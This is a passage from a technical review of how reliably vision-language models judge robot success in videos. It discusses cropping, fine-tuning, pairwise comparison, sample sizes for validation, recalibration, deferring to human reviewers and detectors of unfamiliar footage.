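The models were mostly wrong (chance is 10%), and the eight wordings changed the score by at most one clip. The answers also barely varied across wordings, and this variation differed by at most 0.03 bits between right and wrong answers. For Cosmos-Reason, the entropy within each answer was a somewhat better guide to errors, averaging 0.24 bits higher when the model was wrong, but that comparison rests on only 11 correct answers.

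An accident in the same project suggests that the wording wasn't the main obstacle. The first version of the clips had the category name printed at the top of every frame, and Cosmos-Reason and Video-LLaVA scored 62% and 70% on it. They could evidently understand the question when the answer was easy to read, so their later failure probably came from trouble interpreting the scene. The test is a clear example of different wordings agreeing on wrong answers, but it included no familiar footage for comparison, and larger models might behave differently.

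All wordings of a question are likely to get the same wrong answer when the error arises before the wording has any effect. If the encoder has lost the deciding detail, every version of the question starts from the same incomplete information. A strong default answer has a similar effect. In a pilot for VISOR, four open models called every video a success, so their agreement didn't help separate successes from failures. Different models can share errors too. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent.

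Asking the opposite question as well might expose some default answers. A judge that tends to answer "yes" when unsure will pass a recording under five versions of "Did the robot succeed?" If the operator also asks "Did the robot fail?", the same tendency produces a contradiction, and the operator can send the recording to a reviewer. But this works only if the judge is unsure. In an example from FailBench, Gemma 4 described a dropped apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. A model that misperceives a scene this way could answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second, and both answers would be consistent but wrong.

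## What helps more than rewording the question?

Training a judge on footage from the place where it will be used can raise its accuracy far more than rewording the question can, but much of the gain may disappear when the footage changes. Cropping the video to the part that matters needs no training and raises accuracy by about two points. Replacing a very small model with a larger one can add more than ten points, although the advantage seems to level off among the strongest models.

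### Showing the judge only what matters

In many FailBench recordings, the verdict depends on a small part of a picture that shows the whole workspace. Navasardyan and colleagues therefore tried cropping the videos in three steps:

1. A model receives four frames from across the attempt and the task instruction. It draws one rectangle around the region that should settle whether the attempt succeeded. Nobody tells it the outcome, so the rectangle can't give the answer away.
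2. A program crops the video from each fixed camera to that rectangle. It leaves video from wrist cameras and other moving cameras whole.
3. The judge receives the cropped video with the same prompt, number of frames and settings as before.

When Gemini 3 Flash both drew the rectangles and judged the videos, its mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 wrong verdicts but turned 160 correct ones wrong. The effect varied widely between collections:

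| What the recordings show | Whole picture | Cropped |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated scenes with a Google robot | 0.693 | 0.800 |
| Robot policies tested in several laboratories | 0.740 | 0.810 |
| Many skills, with a person steering the robot | 0.655 | 0.701 |
| Assembling parts on a task board | 0.567 | 0.591 |
| Simulated tasks from Meta-World and LIBERO | 0.857 | 0.837 |
| Moving items between bins | 0.918 | 0.873 |

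About a third of the average gain came from the simulated Google robot. On the other collections, cropping corrected 165 verdicts and made 134 correct ones wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The score on assembly also stayed close to 0.5, so cropping didn't solve the problem of judging physical contact.

Cropping seems to help by removing distractions rather than by showing more detail. In a second experiment, Gemini drew the rectangles and Gemma 4 judged the videos. Gemma scored 0.768 on whole pictures and 0.787 on cropped ones. Blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well, at 0.784, even though the important region stayed the same size. Enlarging the cropped region to fill the frame gave only 0.774.

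The quality of the rectangle matters too. Gemma scored 0.775 when it drew its own rectangles. But good rectangles don't help every judge. The ones that raised Gemini's score by almost 11 points on the simulated Google robot didn't improve Gemma's.

The choice of frames can matter more than the crop. Chen found that RoboJev's AUROC on the unseen domains was 0.890 with ten frames from the main camera, but 0.776 with only the final frame from each camera. A few frames may provide most of this benefit, since RoboJev's base model did only slightly better with ten frames than with four.

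Cropping and frame selection work on existing recordings and need no labels. An operator who controls the cameras or the simulator can also add a view or change the textures, changes that made a large difference in the block-stacking and kneeling experiments described earlier.

Navasardyan and colleagues combined judges without changing the video and gained little. A majority vote of the three strongest judges scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best judge alone, at about three times the cost. On assembly, the vote scored only 0.55.

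They had hoped for more because the judges seemed to make different mistakes. But of the recordings that at least one of Gemini and Gemma misjudged, both misjudged 27%. If each had misjudged a quarter of the recordings independently, the overlap would have been 0.0625 / 0.4375, or 14%, about half of what was observed.

### One broad verdict or several narrow ones?

An operator can also replace the question "Is this recording acceptable?" with several questions about particular faults. The evidence for this approach comes from Scale, a company that sells AI training data. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026), the company's own account, describes how it checks robot demonstrations before using them for training. People had rejected 292 of the 4,088 demonstrations in one sample (7.1%).

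In the first setup, a model received the full rulebook, some examples and a recording, and gave a single verdict. When it received whole videos, it caught more bad recordings but rejected too many good ones. When it received a few frames, it kept more good recordings but missed most of the bad ones. Asking the same model to check its verdict made it more cautious but no more useful.

The team then built separate checks for camera faults, unfinished tasks, objects lost from the workspace and overlapping actions. For each check, the model received a contact sheet, a single image of labelled frames from throughout the recording. The sheet always included the last few frames, because many faulty recordings looked normal until the picture turned green at the very end.

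This worked best for green pictures, pixelation and other colour faults. The model caught most of them, slightly fewer than a simple image-processing program did, but it raised fewer false alarms. Blur was harder to distinguish from ordinary movement and lighting. The checks for unfinished tasks and lost objects could pick out recordings worth reviewing but couldn't replace human reviewers. The company recommends that a person confirm every rejection.

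Choghari and colleagues don't give error rates for these checks or name the models. They also changed the questions and the frames together, so we can't tell how much the narrower questions helped. For the green pictures, showing the right frames may have helped more than the narrower questions. A narrow question also can't correct a model that misperceives the event, but GPT-4V's safety verdicts improved greatly when people told it which events hadn't happened.

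Several checks also produce more false alarms than one. If four checks each wrongly flag 3% of good recordings, and their errors are independent, together they flag

1 − 0.97⁴ = 11.5%.

In the company's sample, that would be about 436 false alarms, more than the 292 recordings that people had rejected.

Some faults can be detected without a vision-language model. On first-person videos of people doing tasks, the company's best system was a small statistical model that used 120 measurements, such as blur, duration and hand position. Its AUROC was 0.80 on recordings made later than its training data, and adding a vision-language model's answers raised this by only 0.0008. Duration alone identified demonstrations that were too slow with an AUROC of 0.96.

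Simple measurements work less well when the fault depends on what the person is doing. When the system automatically approves the half of the videos it is most confident about, it lets through 4% of those with badly placed hands and 17% of those in which the person leans on something for support. When it approves 70% of the videos, it lets through 52% of the leaning ones. The hardest faults to catch are actions that make no sense, such as spraying a knife instead of sharpening it, because the movement, lighting and duration all look normal. Judging whether a robot did the right task is often a problem of this kind.

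### Training on the footage the judge will see

Training produces the largest gains when the new footage resembles the training footage. *Adapting Vision-Language Models for Evaluating World Models* (Hendriksen, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) presents UNIVERSE, a method for judging video from world models. A world model predicts what a simulated world will look like next, given the previous frames and the player's actions. The world model in this study imitated the combat game Bleeding Edge.

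The researchers cut recordings of real games into 32,453 training clips of 14 frames each. A program then generated 194,718 questions and answers from the players' controller logs and the game's data, covering what a character was doing and which character it was. Nobody had to label the clips by hand, but the method needs access to the game's records.

They started with PaliGemma 2, an open model with three billion parameters, and gave it eight evenly spaced frames from each clip. Training minimised

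−Σ log P(aₜ | frames, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

where aₜ is the t-th token of the correct answer. The sum is large when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. Four fifths of the training examples were about actions, because the model learned to recognise characters much faster.

Before training, PaliGemma 2 answered 47.6% of yes-or-no questions about actions correctly, close to chance. After four passes through the training data, it answered 93.0% correctly on other clips from the game. The researchers changed only the layer connecting the image encoder to the language model, or 0.07% of the parameters. The encoder's output must therefore already have contained most of the necessary information, but the model couldn't use it before training.

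To test the trained model on generated video, Hendriksen and colleagues had people rate 1,440 of its answers. Partly correct answers counted as half. The table gives the percentage of answers that were correct, averaged over the maps in each row:

| Footage | Actions, yes-or-no questions | Actions, all questions | Characters, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar map, larger world model | 98.3 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
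| Six new maps, larger world model | 84.5 | 73.5 | 95.5 |
| Familiar map, smaller world model | 92.9 | 56.6 | 52.4 |

Moving to new maps had little effect on the overall average, but accuracy on yes-or-no questions about actions fell by about 14 points. On the worst map it was 68.3%, though each map had only 30 clips. The smaller world model's blurrier video lowered the overall average much more, even on a familiar map. The raters left out answers they couldn't assess from the video, so missing information probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

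The raters were some of the paper's authors, and they saw the model's answer before rating it, which may have made them more lenient. The researchers report a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, which measures how well the human raters agreed with each other, not with the model. All the footage came from one game, so the study doesn't show whether the training would help elsewhere.

RoboJev's robot training was similarly limited, raising its score by seven points on the familiar robot but not at all on the unseen domains. Even on the familiar robot, much of the gain didn't extend to new tasks. On 80 recordings of two tasks that Chen had left out of the robot training, RoboJev scored 92.5% and its base model 91.3%, a difference of one recording.

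In 2024, *Vision-Language Models for Robot Success Detection* reported the same pattern for MiniGPT-4, an early open model. The model could become an accurate judge after training on a handful of recordings from the target setting, but what it learned in one environment transferred poorly to another. An operator training a judge should therefore collect at least some labelled recordings from each new setting.

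### Comparing two videos

A judge may be too strict or too lenient on every recording from an unfamiliar set-up, but this shared error cancels when the judge compares two recordings from that set-up. An error that affects only one recording, for example because the gripper hides the peg, doesn't cancel.

In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) used comparisons of this kind to rank robot policies. They collected the videos in a simulator matched to a real robot and its surroundings. This required accurate models of the robot and cameras, and 3D scans of most of the objects. They recorded 3,525 attempts by a person steering the real robot, then replayed the movements in the simulator, adjusting the objects' starting positions when a replay failed. They used the successful replays to train a simulated version of each policy.

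The matching worked well for success rates. Over six policies and seven tasks, the real and simulated rates differed by 2.1 percentage points on average and 7.0 at most.

The judge first describes each video in writing, covering how smooth and continuous the movement is, whether the task succeeds and how well the robot controls its force. It then receives two descriptions, without the videos, and must choose the better attempt. A standard method called the Bradley–Terry model turns many such choices into a ranking. It gives each policy i a quality score θᵢ, so that the probability of preferring policy i to policy j is

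e^(θᵢ) / (e^(θᵢ) + e^(θⱼ)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If θᵢ is higher by 1, it is 73%.

Wang and colleagues tested eight open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 200 pairs of videos, comparing the models' choices with the majority view of three people. The models agreed with people 82.9% of the time on the LIBERO simulator, which the researchers had not matched to a real robot. For the simulator they had matched, the researchers report average agreement of 91.9%, although the figures for the eight models average 90.9%.

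The higher figure doesn't show that matching made the judges more accurate. The two tests used different robots and tasks, and the policies in the matched simulator differed more in quality, which may have made the choices easier. Even the three people all chose the same video in only 78.5% of the LIBERO pairs, so two of them agreed on about 86% of pairs on average.

When the researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions, the models still preferred the same video 91.5% of the time. In close cases, the models slightly favoured whichever came first, so the main test put the videos in random order. An operator could also ask in both orders and send the case to a person if the answers conflict. But the swap reused the same written descriptions, so it couldn't reveal errors in how the model had perceived the videos. If a description wrongly says that a dropped cup is on the shelf, the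 judge can make the same wrong choice in either order.

Wang and colleagues didn't have the same models judge each video separately, so we can't tell how much the comparisons improved accuracy. Comparisons can rank policies, but they always produce a winner, even when both attempts failed. A monitor that has to raise an alarm would therefore need something else, such as a recording of a known success to compare against.

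### How far does a stronger model get?

If the judge is very small, changing the model is likely to help more than cropping. In FailBench, Qwen3-VL's mean balanced accuracy was 0.53 with two billion parameters, 0.65 with four billion and 0.69 with eight billion. Gemma 4, with 31 billion, scored 0.75. But on assembly, the three Qwen models scored 0.51, 0.53 and 0.49, so size made no clear difference. Cropping still helped the two strongest judges, so a better model doesn't make it unnecessary.

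Using a larger model helped less in the comparisons of LIBERO videos. For Qwen3-VL, agreement with people rose from 80.5% with the smallest model tested (4 billion parameters) to 87.0% with the largest (32 billion). For Gemma 3, it fell from 84.0% with 12 billion parameters to 82.0% with 27 billion.

Chen's results suggest that the benefit also levels off among recent models, at least on unfamiliar robots. Given four frames from the unseen domains, the small model Intern-Decision-4B had a balanced accuracy of 68.8%, while JEV-27B-VL, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol all scored between 77% and 80%. OpenAI's two models had almost no advantage over JEV-27B-VL, an open model with 27 billion parameters. Wrong labels or missing information may limit all of them, and the test didn't include models released since.

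Stronger models seemed to help on the two tasks that Chen left out of RoboJev's training. Astra and Sol both scored 96.3%, compared with RoboJev's 92.5%, although they received fewer frames. The difference is only three recordings out of 80.

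## How can one tell whether a judge works on a new set of videos?

The most reliable way is to have people label a sample of the new videos, then compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. With about 200 labelled failures, one can measure the share the judge catches to within four or five percentage points. Disagreement between judges, low confidence and detectors of unfamiliar images are warning signs that take less work to check, but all can miss errors that labels would reveal.

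### Which clips to label

The clips used to test a judge should be a random sample of the footage it will evaluate. A good score on other footage is weak evidence that the judge will work on this footage. Navasardyan and colleagues give the example of WorldGym, a project that measured GPT-4o's balanced accuracy at 0.89 on labelled robot recordings. The project then used GPT-4o to judge generated videos, on which its accuracy could be quite different.

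Random sampling requires a lot of labelling when failures are rare. If 2% of attempts fail, people have to label about 2,500 clips to find 50 failures. Labelling only the clips that the judge flags takes less work but leaves out the failures it missed.

Suppose a monitor flags 3,512 of 10,000 recordings, and reviewers find 180 failures among them. The reviewers then check 300 of the 6,488 recordings that the monitor passed and find no failures. Up to about 1% of the passed recordings, or about 65, could still show failures. The monitor could therefore have caught as few as 73% of all the failures.

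People should label the clips without seeing the judge's verdicts. When Wang and colleagues compared robot policies, three people rated each pair of videos independently, in random order and without being told which policy was which. Even so, all three agreed on only 80.0% of the pairs from the simulator that was matched to a real robot. Letting people answer "can't tell" when a clip doesn't show the outcome also helps.

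Clips that are easy to label aren't a random sample. In *PhAIL* (2026), a test of policies on real robots, a program used gripper sensor data to count successes. Its count matched the operator's log in 573 of 995 episodes, and a person reviewed the other 422. The matching episodes were mostly clean, while the others included dropped objects and partial successes. Testing a judge only on the matching episodes would probably overestimate its accuracy.

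### How many clips are enough?

In *OSCAR*'s check on real clips, GPT-5 judged 78 of 100 correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 85%. The separate rates for successes and failures are less certain because each comes from only 50 clips. For example, GPT-5 recognised 33 of 50 successes, which gives an interval of 52% to 78%.

The table shows how the interval narrows with more failures, if the judge always catches 90% of those in the sample:

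| Labelled failures | Caught | 95% interval for the true catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% |

For large samples, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the measured rate and n is the number of clips. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many clips. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared a fine-tuned judge's scores with human scores on more than 5,000 videos. The scores were identical 87.8% of the time, with a margin of about one percentage point.

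These calculations assume that the clips are independent. Twenty clips of the same robot at the same table may all show the same difficulty, so they provide less information than twenty clips from different scenes.

### Errors that an average hides

An overall error rate can hide a kind of failure that the judge almost always misses. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a simulated task where a robot arm must place a cube in a tray. The attempt fails if the robot is still holding the cube above the tray floor. From a low front camera, the gap beneath the cube is obvious when the cube is above the tray's rim, but the rim can hide the gap when the cube is lower.

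The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, saw only the final frame. In the original test, it correctly rejected every failure in this task from this camera, but all the hovering cubes in that test were above the rim. The researchers then tested cubes hovering above and below the rim in 40 scenes. The judge wrongly passed none of the 160 failures above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. Much of this error may be due to information missing from the frame, and a person might make the same mistake, but an operator would still need to know about it.

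A validated judge can also become less reliable because the robot improves. Guan and colleagues trained the robot using only successes confirmed by the simulator, so the judge had no influence on the training. They compared the results with those of an untrained robot, averaging over 20 runs:

| Measure | Untrained robot | Trained robot |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeed | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with a hovering cube | 15.9% | 1.8% |
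| Hovering cubes that the judge passes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| All attempts that end with a hovering cube the judge passes | 5.0% | 0.9% |

Training removed most of the hovering failures, but a larger share of those that remained were below the rim. The judge therefore made fewer mistakes in total but missed a larger share of these failures. Some of this change came from how the training method updated the robot's movements, since the miss rate also rose, to 41.4%, when the researchers updated the robot using all its attempts, including failures. Other training methods might leave different failures. But the original miss rate no longer applied here, so it makes sense to label new clips whenever the policy changes substantially.

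Results should therefore include both error rates for each camera, scene and type of failure. Dividing the sample this way can leave few clips in each group. Two hundred failures spread evenly over four cameras and five types leave ten in each group, and a judge that catches all ten could still have a true miss rate of 26%. It may be best to start with a broad sample, then collect more clips wherever the errors seem to cluster.

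### Free labels from a simulator

A simulator tracks the position of every object, so a program can label each attempt without human help. The simulator can also render the same moment from several viewpoints. Guan and colleagues rendered 348 final states from four viewpoints each, so any difference in a judge's verdicts on the same state came from the viewpoint. A simulator can also produce matched pairs of successes and failures, like those in the grid-world test.

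*Robot-Factored World Models via Robot Rendering* checked GPT-5.4 against simulator labels before using it to compare two video generators. GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels on 209 of 256 of the simulator's own clips (81.6%, with a 95% interval of about 76% to 86%).

The researchers then took 160 of those 209 clips, half successes and half failures, for their main comparison. Each generator predicted what would happen in these clips, and GPT-5.4 judged the generated videos. Its verdicts matched the true outcomes 75.0% of the time for the new generator and 70.6% for the older method. On all 256 clips, the figures were 66.4% and 64.5%.

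The selection raised both scores and more than doubled the gap between them. The new generator led by seven clips on the 160 selected clips, but by only five on all 256. By subtraction, the older method led by two on the 96 clips left out, where both scored just above 50%. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the selected clips make the new generator's advantage look clearer than it is.

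The selection was sensible because a poor verdict on the generated version is weak evidence about the generator if the real video doesn't show the outcome. The researchers chose the clips without looking at the judge's verdicts on generated videos and reported the full results in an appendix.

But a correct verdict doesn't prove that the outcome was visible. If GPT-5.4 could tell the outcome in 162 clips and guessed at random in the other 94, it would guess 47 correctly and still total 209. More than a fifth of the "visible" clips would then be lucky guesses. The selection also removes every clip where the outcome was visible but the judge misread it. A fairer filter would have people decide which clips show the outcome, without seeing the judge's verdicts.

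The same paper's second test used generated videos of 50 successful and 50 failed attempts from another simulator, and most of the judge's errors were missed successes. On the new generator's videos, the judge identified 48 failures but only 18 successes, for an accuracy of 66%. On the older method's videos, it identified 49 failures and no successes. The judge or the generator could have caused the missed successes, and checking the judge on the original videos of the same attempts would help to tell which.

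Simulator labels are useful for finding a judge's weaknesses, but they only measure its accuracy on simulated footage. A judge that will be used on videos from a real robot still needs to be tested on a labelled sample from that robot's cameras.

### When judges agree with each other

Without labels, researchers sometimes choose judges by how well they agree with one another. Nilaksh, Jha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Reconstruction or Semantics?*, which compares world models for robotics. A robot policy acted inside each world model, and three open vision-language models judged the resulting videos. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa and kept the two judges that agreed most, InternVL3.5-14B and Qwen3.6-27B, although their agreement was only moderate. An attempt counted as a success only if both judges passed it.

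Choosing the pair of judges that agree most often can discard the best judge. Suppose a set of clips shows 50 successes and 50 failures. Judges A and B pass all the successes and the same 25 failures, so each is 75% accurate and they agree on every clip. Judge C is 90% accurate but makes mostly different mistakes, so it agrees with each of them on only about 70 clips. This procedure would keep A and B and drop C.

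Text judges share many errors. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 models disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three tasks. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item per task. Hard items or disputed labels could explain some of these cases, but a unanimous verdict didn't guarantee a correct answer.

Disagreement between two judges is more informative than agreement, because when they give opposite pass-or-fail verdicts, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 40% of clips, their error rates add up to at least 40%.

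The two judges that Nilaksh and colleagues chose disagreed completely on some tasks. For one world model, Qwen passed all eight attempts at folding a cloth and InternVL passed none, so their average accuracy on those attempts must have been 50%. They agreed much more on simple tasks, such as closing an oven.

Requiring both judges to pass an attempt should reduce false passes, but it also rejects a success if either judge misses it. The researchers acknowledge that the choice of judge affects their results. They also support their main conclusion with measures that don't use these judges, such as how well each world model works for planning a robot's actions. The ranking of world models may therefore be sound, but without human labels we can't know how accurate the success rates are.

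### Adjusting the judge with local labels

If the judge ranks the new clips well but its probabilities are too high or too low, a modest set of labels can correct them. Let d be the difference between the judge's scores for the tokens "true" and "false". A common correction is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ad + b))),

where a and b are the values that best fit the labelled clips. The value a does the same job as the temperature in RoboJev's formula, while b raises or lowers all the probabilities, so it can correct a judge that has become too pessimistic in a new laboratory.

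The labelled set should have the same success rate as the real footage, or the operator has to adjust b. If half the labelled clips are successes but 98% of real attempts succeed, b should increase by ln(0.98/0.02), or about 3.9. This raises a clip's rating from 50% to 98%.

Choosing a threshold takes many labelled clips because its position depends on only a few of them. To catch 90% of 50 labelled failures, for example, the operator has to put the threshold just below the scores of the five failures that look most like successes. A different sample could move it a lot. The operator should also measure the final error rates on labelled clips that were not used to set the threshold.

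Recalibration can't separate successes from failures that get the same scores. If a cube hovering below the tray's rim scores as high as one resting in the tray, any threshold that rejects the hovering cube will also reject the resting one.

### Sending doubtful clips to a person

An operator can let the judge decide only the clips it is confident about and send the rest to a person. The share the judge decides is called coverage. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, Ortiz (2026) tested this with Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, on 300 multiple-choice questions about everyday videos. The model had to state its confidence from 0 to 1.

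| Minimum confidence | Coverage | Error rate among accepted answers | Wrong answers accepted | Questions for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 23.6% | 70 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 63.7% | 9.4% | 18 | 109 |
| 0.92 | 17.3% | 1.9% | 1 | 248 |

Raising the minimum from 0 to 0.71 adds 105 reviews and avoids 52 errors, or about two reviews per error avoided. Raising it from 0.71 to 0.92 adds 139 more reviews and avoids only 17 more errors, or about eight reviews per error avoided. If people always answer correctly, the 0.92 minimum is worthwhile only when avoiding an error is worth more than about eight reviews. The error rate at 0.92 is also uncertain, because one mistake in 52 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to 10%.

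Ortiz then cut the number of frames from as many as 18 to six. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, which Ortiz takes as evidence that its confidence doesn't reflect missing information. But its overall error rate rose only from 23.6% to 27.4%, so there was little reason to expect a sharp fall in confidence. The minimum confidence threshold of 0.71 still worked in this test, since the error rate among the answers that met it stayed at about 9%. However, coverage dropped to 53.7%, so more questions went to people.

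Showing the model only the first half of each video gives better support for Ortiz's concern. Accuracy fell from 82.4% to 77.3%, while the average probability the model assigned to its chosen answer fell only from 0.871 to 0.861.

Other tests suggest that a model's confidence predicts its errors poorly. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested 12 open models. Scores calculated from token probabilities had an average AUROC of about 0.55 to 0.58 for telling right answers from wrong ones, and stated confidence was close to chance. Methods that compare several sampled answers did best, but one of them took 11 times the computation. In *HARMONY* (2025), the AUROC of several confidence measures fell steadily as the share of unfamiliar questions increased.

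Doubtful clips should usually go to a person rather than another model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that text judges agreed with each other more than with human labels, and that passing difficult cases from one judge to another helped little.

### Can software detect unfamiliar footage?

Automatic detectors of unfamiliar images work well when those images differ greatly from familiar ones. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.99 in such cases.

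Performance is much worse when the difference is subtle. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested nine detectors that use CLIP:

| Test | AUROC, worst to best detector |
|---|---|
| Standard tests with very different images | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Closely related classes, such as two dog breeds | 0.67 to 0.81 |
| Closely related classes, with changes of style or quality | 0.62 to 0.75 |
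| Wildlife photographs, including new camera locations | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| Satellite images, including other years | 0.51 to 0.56 |

If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images follow bell curves of the same width, a detector that wrongly flags 10% of familiar images would catch 85% of unfamiliar ones at an AUROC of 0.95, 37% at 0.75 and 13% at 0.55.

These detectors are also tested on a different task from the one an operator needs. Noda and colleagues count an image as unfamiliar only if it shows a new class, such as an animal species that isn't on the list. They count a known species photographed by a new camera as familiar, so a perfect detector would ignore the new camera. For a judge of robot videos, the new camera might be what causes the errors. The tests also used still images, so they are only indirect evidence about video.

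Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise the more general objection that many detectors don't measure whether an image is unfamiliar to a model. These detectors flag an image when the model is uncertain about it or when its features are far from those of the training images. But a model can be confident about something new and uncertain about something it has seen often. Li, Lu and colleagues also argue that larger models and more data don't remove this problem.

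Some monitors look for unusual activity inside the robot's policy instead of in the video. Many need only successful attempts to set their threshold, which is useful when failures are rare. But each works only with the policy it monitors, and Navasardyan and colleagues note that such monitors also lose accuracy with clutter, new lighting or new objects.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar footage would miss the judge's errors on familiar footage. When the cube hovered just below the tray's rim, the robot, tray and camera were the same as in the successful attempts, so a detector would have been unlikely to flag the footage. The judge was still wrong more than nine times out of ten.
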